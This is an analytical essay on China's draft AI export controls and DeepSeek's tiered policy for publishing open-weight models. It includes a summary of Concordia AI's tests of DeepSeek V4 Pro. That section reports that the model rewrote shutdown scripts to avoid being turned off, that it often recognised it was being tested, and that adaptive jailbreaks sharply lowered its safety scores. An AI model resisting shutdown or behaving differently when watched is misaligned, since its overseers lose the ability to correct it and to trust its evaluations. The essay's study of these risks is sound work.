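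China's wish to protect its technology from rivals explains more of the list. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) say the country now exports technology as well as importing it, and must prevent its core technologies from leaking abroad. The previous revision, in July 2025, added battery manufacturing methods, which CSET took as a sign that China was confident of leading the world in them. The new draft covers both large AI models and polysilicon factories. The ministry cites military uses of solar power, but industrial advantage is the more obvious connection.

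But publication also gives rivals the technology. If Beijing mainly wanted to deny foreigners China's best models, it would not make open release so easy. The government seems to value the foreign users and influence that open models bring more than keeping their weights secret. It still seems to want control over unpublished technology, such as closed models, chip designs and cluster software.

Another likely motive is keeping companies in China. Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes an AI agent, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. In December, Meta agreed to buy it for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Chinese regulators began investigating within two weeks and prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and in August Manus said it was independent again. Rong argues that the case pushed Beijing to make such interventions systematic. New outbound investment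 rules, effective 1 July, govern the movement of companies and their shares, and the export catalogue specifies which technology companies may not freely take abroad.

The registration duty and the low threshold for agents both support this explanation, and neither would do much to stop a hacker. The duty applies when a technology's owner becomes foreign, even if no model file leaves the country, and agents are the kind of product Manus made.

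The controls may also help Beijing bargain with Washington. Rong describes the list as a bargaining chip in international talks on AI governance. China and the United States had recently agreed to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods and start talks on AI. In China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026), the trade specialist Wendy Cutler warns that the proposal shows how fragile their trade truce is and that the United States may retaliate. Five days after announcing the draft, China's Commerce Ministry objected to American sanctions on Chinese AI companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

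The ministry denies this, calling the revision routine and not directed at any country, as Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports. The ministry has revised the catalogue several times since 2001, and it was consulting companies on AI months before the October announcement, so a dispute that autumn can't have been the original reason. Bargaining could still have affected the timing. If Beijing drops or delays the AI items in return for an American concession, the bargaining explanation will become much stronger.

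Different motives seem to explain different parts of the draft. Concern about misuse best explains the hacking items, and concern about losing companies best explains the registration rules. The treatment of large models looks like a compromise between protecting technology and spreading it, with room to change the balance later. *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a Straits Times column by Catherine Thorbecke, argues that Beijing is making clear that it can stop the flow of models, although it is not doing so now.

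### The companies' objections

During the July consultations, people in the industry warned regulators that tighter controls could slow innovation and make Chinese companies less competitive by limiting foreign use of their models. The objection was strongest against a ban on foreign downloads. Start-ups such as Moonshot depend on other companies to host their models, and a foreign host cannot run a model without its weights.

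In its full reply, published with the draft, the ministry says it consulted major companies beforehand and took their situation into account. It says that most items have specific technical limits, that products made with listed technologies are not covered, and that the ministries will remove technologies from the list once they are no longer advanced. It also promises that most AI technology will remain free to export.

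The draft largely meets the companies' main objection by replacing the reported ban on downloads with an automatic licence. Companies probably influenced this change, although the government had its own reasons to keep models spreading. But a developer has to judge for itself whether its next model will rank in the top ten on the day it signs a contract, and it may not know. The ministry could also make automatic licences harder to get once the system exists.

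Foreign customers also have to consider that possibility. In its account of the summer talks, Gradient Flow advised businesses that rely on a Chinese open model to have a backup and avoid products that work with only one family of models. The American order in June similarly damaged customers' confidence in Anthropic. Even if a government never uses a control, its companies can lose sales if customers fear that it might.

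### Whether an export rule can stop a release at home

An export rule applies only when technology leaves the country, so in principle a developer could publish a model inside China without a licence. But foreigners can also use a public download page, and uploading weights to Hugging Face, an American site, sends them abroad immediately.

A model released publicly in China would almost certainly become public everywhere, even if its developer tried to limit downloads to people in China, for example by checking identities on a Chinese site. A single downloader could copy the file to a foreign server. If each downloader had a one in a thousand chance of doing so, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10 per cent with 100 downloaders and more than 99.9 per cent with 10,000.

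If Beijing wanted to keep a model's weights in the country, it would have to stop the developer from publishing them. Refusing an export licence could have that effect, in which case the export rule would also determine what Chinese users could download. The rule would have much less control over a model that a Chinese company kept to itself or shared with selected Chinese customers. Domestic law would still govern dangerous use within China.

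The government would also have to act before a developer first uploads a model. An automatic licence gives officials notice of a release but little time to examine the model, especially if they issue the licence as soon as the developer applies. For the licence to work as a safety check, the government would need to add a test for dangerous capabilities and be willing to refuse developers whose models failed it.

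## DeepSeek's rules for publishing its strongest models

The Chinese government does not yet require developers to test a model for dangerous capabilities before publishing its weights, but DeepSeek has promised to do so. On 3 December 2026, it released a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks, the severe harms that frontier models could cause across society. The policy relies heavily on relative thresholds, meaning that what DeepSeek must do before publishing a model depends mainly on how that model compares with other developers' models.

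DeepSeek still intends to publish weights. 赵 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* that the company does not regard openness itself as a risk and wants to manage the risks of open release while keeping the benefits. One benefit it cites is that security teams can run a model on their own computers.

### What DeepSeek tests

The policy covers four risk areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Harmful manipulation means using persuasion or deception to change people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. DeepSeek's examples include a model that copies itself, resists changes to its goals, seeks power, or builds and improves other AI models on its own.

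In each area, DeepSeek asks three questions:

1. What is the model able to do?
2. Is it inclined to do it?
3. Can the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level?

DeepSeek distinguishes what a model can do from what it tends to do, because a model that can deceive people may seldom try to (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). The distinction is most useful for loss of control, where the danger comes from what the model does unprompted. A low tendency to cause harm is less reassuring for misuse, because someone who downloads a model that refuses harmful requests can fine-tune it to comply.

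DeepSeek assesses a model's safeguards separately for hosted access and open weights, because the filters on its website and API do not come with a download. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that each type of release also needs its own approval, so DeepSeek could sell access to a model while keeping its weights private.

Before publishing any model, DeepSeek must test it in all four areas with the service's filters switched off. Without the filters, the tested model is closer to what a downloader receives, but it still has its trained refusals, which OpenAI removed in its tests of gpt-oss. If DeepSeek does nothing more than switch off the filters, its tests will understate what a determined attacker could do.

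DeepSeek then combines the test results with an analysis of how each harm could happen. According to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), DeepSeek records how severe and how likely the harm is, how uncertain the estimate is, and how much the release adds to risk, both by itself and cumulatively.

### The three tiers

DeepSeek compares each model with the strongest models anyone can download and with the leading hosted models. It assigns the model a separate tier in each risk area, regardless of overall rankings, so a model with ordinary general abilities can still be in the highest tier for biology.

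| Tier | The model's level in a risk area | What DeepSeek needs before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | A passed safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards, consideration of a staged release, and committee approval |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | A red-line analysis showing a documented safety margin, and committee approval |

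For an L2 model, DeepSeek must prioritize safeguards that still work after release, such as removing dangerous material from the training data. For an L3 model, it must keep the weights private unless the analysis shows that the remaining risk is far enough below the red line, a level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that DeepSeek must also keep traceable written records of that analysis.

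If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek will not go ahead with the release. It may instead pause the release, switch to a different version of the model, or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

A staged release, like Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 in August, can reveal problems while the developer still controls the weights.

Published accounts of the tiers differ on what DeepSeek compares. 刘 and Yicai Global describe a comparison of capabilities, while 程 describes L1 as a comparison of risk. These comparisons can give different results when a weaker model is much cheaper to use. By UK AISI's cost estimates for its simulated network attack, $46 would buy one attempt with GLM-5.2 or 38 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

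Suppose GLM-5.2 succeeded in 10 per cent of attempts and DeepSeek V4-Pro in 1 per cent. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 38 attempts with DeepSeek's model would have about a 32 per cent chance of at least one success, compared with 10 per cent for a single attempt with GLM-5.2. DeepSeek's model would be less capable but more dangerous when used by someone who had little money but enough time to keep trying.

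The choice of test also matters. If DeepSeek had trained GLM-5.3 and treated Claude Mythos 5 as the frontier, Z.ai's test results would have placed the model at L3 for finding software flaws but not for exploiting them. DeepSeek's testers would have had to decide which ability mattered more.

DeepSeek may also find it hard to measure the frontier. If it can test only the public versions of hosted models, which refuse many dangerous tasks, it may underestimate the frontier and err on the side of caution by putting more of its own models in L3.

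### How a rival's release changes a tier

A model can move to a lower tier without becoming less capable. Suppose DeepSeek uses a single cybersecurity score, the best open-weight model scores 60, and the best hosted model scores 80. The table uses these invented scores to follow two DeepSeek models as competing models improve.

| DeepSeek's model | Best open-weight model | Best hosted model | Tier |
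|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 60 | 80 | L2 |
| 65 | 70 | 80 | L1 |
| 82 | 70 | 80 | L3 |
| 82 | 70 | 90 | L2 |

At first, the model that scores 65 is L2, so DeepSeek needs a red-line analysis and its committee's approval to publish it. Then a rival publishes a model that scores 70. DeepSeek's model becomes L1 and needs only the ordinary safety assessment, although its capabilities have not changed.

The argument for this result is based on marginal risk. Suppose the harm people do with open-weight models grows by 10 per cent for each point in the best available score. If the best open-weight model scores 60, publishing one that scores 65 would increase the harm by about 61 per cent. If a model that scores 70 is already public, publishing the 65 model would add almost no harm.

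The objection is that developers can gradually lower each other's standards. Suppose several companies take turns publishing models, each scoring two points higher than the last. Each release increases the harm by 21 per cent, which its developer might consider acceptable. After ten releases, the best open-weight model scores 80 and the harm is 6.7 times what it was at the start.

DeepSeek's L1 releases cannot raise the open-weight standard, because an L1 model is by definition weaker than the best open-weight model in the relevant area. DeepSeek can raise the standard only by publishing an L2 or L3 model, which requires a red-line analysis. But if a rival without such a policy raises it first, DeepSeek can follow with much less scrutiny.

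The policy therefore gives DeepSeek a reason to wait for someone else to publish first. Waiting is bad for business, because the company that publishes the best open-weight model gets the most attention and users. But open-weight models had recently been only months behind closed ones in hacking, so the wait might be short. Unless the red lines prevent a release, the tiers may mostly delay the publication of dangerous models rather than stop it.

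The marginal-risk argument does not support the other change in the table. The model that scores 82 moves from L3 to L2 because another company, such as an American one, launches a hosted model that scores 90. Attackers can't download the hosted model's weights, so publishing DeepSeek's model would still raise the best open-weight score from 70 to 82.

DeepSeek would still have to analyse the L2 model against its red lines and get the committee's approval. But the default would no longer be against publishing it, even though the marginal risk of doing so had not fallen.

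### How much the red lines can prevent

According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek's policy refers to red-line categories from the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, published by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. The framework covers risk identification, thresholds, analysis, evaluation, mitigation and governance, according to AI45Lab, which publishes the framework's documents.

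The framework's first version had two kinds of threshold, yellow lines for early warning and red lines for intolerable risk. A developer could release a model below the yellow lines as usual, but a model above them needed stronger safeguards. If a model crossed a red line, the developer had to suspend its deployment or development.

Developers using that version were to consider what the model could do, who might misuse it, and where it would run. A hacking ability that was tolerable in a monitored service could therefore be intolerable in a downloadable model. Researchers applied the method to seven areas, including self-replication, strategic deception and collusion between models, which would mostly count as loss of control under DeepSeek's policy.

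A red line of this kind is absolute, so a rival's release does not move it. Suppose DeepSeek's red line for cybersecurity corresponds to a score of 75, the best open-weight model scores 70, and the frontier is still at 80. DeepSeek could publish a model that scores 72 if its committee approved, but would have to withhold one that scores 77. If every developer followed the same rule, the step-by-step rise in open-weight models' scores would stop at 75.

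Suppose a rival without that rule publishes a model that scores 78. DeepSeek's model at 77 becomes L1, which does not require a red-line analysis. DeepSeek might still withhold it, because the company has promised not to release any model whose remaining risk it finds unacceptable, and its assessment includes the cumulative risk. But its staff would find it hard to argue against publishing a model when a stronger one was already available, so the red line may only stop DeepSeek from being the first to cross it.

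DeepSeek could close this gap by requiring a red-line analysis for every model above a fixed level of ability, whatever its tier. This would require more testing, and it would sometimes keep a model private when attackers already had a better one. But a careless rival could no longer determine how closely DeepSeek examined its own models.

The safety margin for L3 models is also hard to judge without numbers. Suppose the red line is 90 and DeepSeek's model scores 82, a margin of eight points. If the test score could be five points too low and an attacker could add ten more by fine-tuning the model, it could be as dangerous as a model that scores 97, and the margin would be far too small. Someone who trusted the tests more, or thought attackers were less skilled, could reasonably consider the same margin sufficient.

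### Concordia AI's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro

A week before releasing the policy, DeepSeek allowed an outside organisation, Concordia AI, to publish an unflattering assessment of one of its models. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers the same risks as the policy, but treats chemical and biological risks separately. It compares the model with the previous version of V4 Pro, from April, and with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

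DeepSeek commissioned the tests and paid Concordia AI a fee agreed in advance, regardless of the results. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. The testers used the model through an API, with and without additional guardrails. This "black-box" method shows how a model responds to prompts, but not what someone could make it do by retraining the weights.

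Concordia AI found that V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas. The model could help users find and exploit software flaws, but could not complete an attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology tests and might help people interpret genetic sequences or work out why a laboratory procedure failed. It also had extensive chemistry knowledge, though less about hazardous compounds than the strongest model in the comparison.

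The model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when testers used jailbreaks that adapted to its responses. Guardrails improved its resistance to these attacks by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest improvement in biology. People who download the weights have no guardrails unless they add their own.

In tests without guardrails, the model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40 per cent of relevant cases to avoid being turned off. With guardrails, it did so in 12 per cent. But the model often recognised that it was being tested, and Concordia AI advises caution in interpreting the results. The rate in real use could be higher or lower.

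Concordia AI also found that V4 Pro had only a limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act secretly over long periods. A model that resists shutdown is less dangerous if it can do little to escape, which illustrates why DeepSeek asks about ability and inclination separately. If a later model kept the same inclination and gained the missing abilities, the risk could grow quickly.

If models are compared by capability, the August version of V4 Pro would probably be L1 in every area, so DeepSeek could have published it under the new policy without a red-line analysis, despite its behaviour in the shutdown tests. If they are compared by risk, the result for manipulation might be different. The August version was less capable of covert manipulation than its predecessor, but even after a large improvement it was clearly less likely than the other models to avoid persuasion on harmful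 topics.

Concordia AI has an interest in both the tests and the policy, because DeepSeek paid it and it helped write the framework that ChinaTechNews links to DeepSeek's red lines. But it published results that were uncomfortable for DeepSeek, which makes it less likely that the relationship distorted them. A better check would be for another organisation to repeat the tests on the weights, which open release makes possible.

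### Who enforces the policy

DeepSeek enforces its own policy. A new AI Science and Technology Ethics Committee supervises the policy and decides whether the company may publish L2 and L3 models. The committee must have at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from the management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can also invite outside experts.

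A committee drawn from these teams will understand the models and the business, but some of its members will also want the next release to succeed. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek requires the teams that test models to be independent of those that manage releases. This separation makes it harder for a product manager to influence test results, but the committee still decides how to act on them. 刘 doubts that companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

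Outsiders will be able to check part of the process. DeepSeek promises to publish a model card with every general-purpose model. In it, the company must confirm that it assessed the model under the policy, summarise the results, including any from outside testers, and give its reasons for the release. Once the weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can repeat the tests to check the results. By then it is too late to stop the release, but the discovery of a serious error would damage confidence in DeepSeek's next assessment.

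Outsiders will find it much harder to judge an L3 decision. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and does not promise to publish its full analyses of safety margins. A company might have good reason to withhold details that would help an attacker, but it could still publish the size of the margin and the uncertainty in its tests, which would reveal little about how to misuse the model.

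DeepSeek also plans to use licences and acceptable-use terms to address the four risks. But it publishes most of its weights under the MIT licence, which allows people to use, change and share them for almost any purpose. After a release, the company will monitor public reports of problems and accept complaints, which may help it improve later models.

China's binding rules do little to fill these gaps, but officials could use non-binding guidance to pressure DeepSeek. In an interview reprinted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng explains that regulators can judge companies against the government's latest AI safety framework even though it is not legally binding. That would give DeepSeek a reason to follow its own policy, though the public would still have no way to enforce it.

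### Why DeepSeek published the policy in December

DeepSeek says it introduced the rules because models are becoming more capable. 钛媒体's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026) quotes the policy's opening, which cites a large jump in models' abilities and research suggesting that frontier models could have systemic consequences. But Concordia AI found DeepSeek's latest tested model weaker than its leading rivals in every area, so that model does not explain the policy's timing well. The company may have been preparing for a much stronger model, or responding to what American and other Chinese models could already do.

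Criticism of DeepSeek's models may also have influenced the company. On 27 October, Reuters' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported weaknesses in one of them. Commissioning Concordia AI and publishing a policy would be a sensible response to such criticism, but DeepSeek may have started both projects before the article appeared. Anthropic's delayed training run is a less likely cause, because DeepSeek would have had only three days after the announcement to write a 12-page policy.

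European rules better explain the policy's contents. The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose models with systemic risk, and a voluntary code of practice describes how developers can comply. The code lists four risks that developers must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. DeepSeek's policy covers almost the same four areas and, like the code, distinguishes what a model can do from what it tends to do.

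DeepSeek had been slower than several Western companies to publish a safety framework. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compared developers' practices with the code in November 2025. It listed safety frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for DeepSeek. Publishing one a year later could make it easier for DeepSeek to offer its models in Europe.

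But the policy may not satisfy European regulators. Under the code, developers should set clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable risk, and DeepSeek's reliance on expert judgement seems to fall short of that. A company can also use the code's structure without intending to comply with it. METR (2025) released an example framework, based mainly on the code, that any developer may copy.

Chinese state pressure fits the timing better. In September 2026, the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* warned of automated cyberattacks and of AI that improves itself faster than people can predict or control. It was written by TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, under the guidance of China's internet regulator. According to 华侨网, it also sets red lines for some ways of downloading and using open-weight models. The proposed export licences followed in October, and the promise of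 new AI legislation in November.

The government had already been encouraging voluntary commitments. In July 2025, a state research institute and several partners released an updated set of industry commitments that added frontier risks (安全内参, 2025). The institute planned to work with signatories through disclosure and testing. DeepSeek's policy and its outside evaluation are both examples of what the institute wanted from companies.

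No public order required DeepSeek to act, so the case for state pressure depends on the sequence of events and on what the company could expect to gain. By writing its own rules before the government did, DeepSeek could show officials that a developer can manage dangerous models without a ban on open weights, an argument it also had a strong commercial interest in making. Expected regulation, mostly in China, therefore explains the December date better than any ability DeepSeek had found in its own models, although rapid progress in models elsewhere was probably one reason regulators were paying attention.
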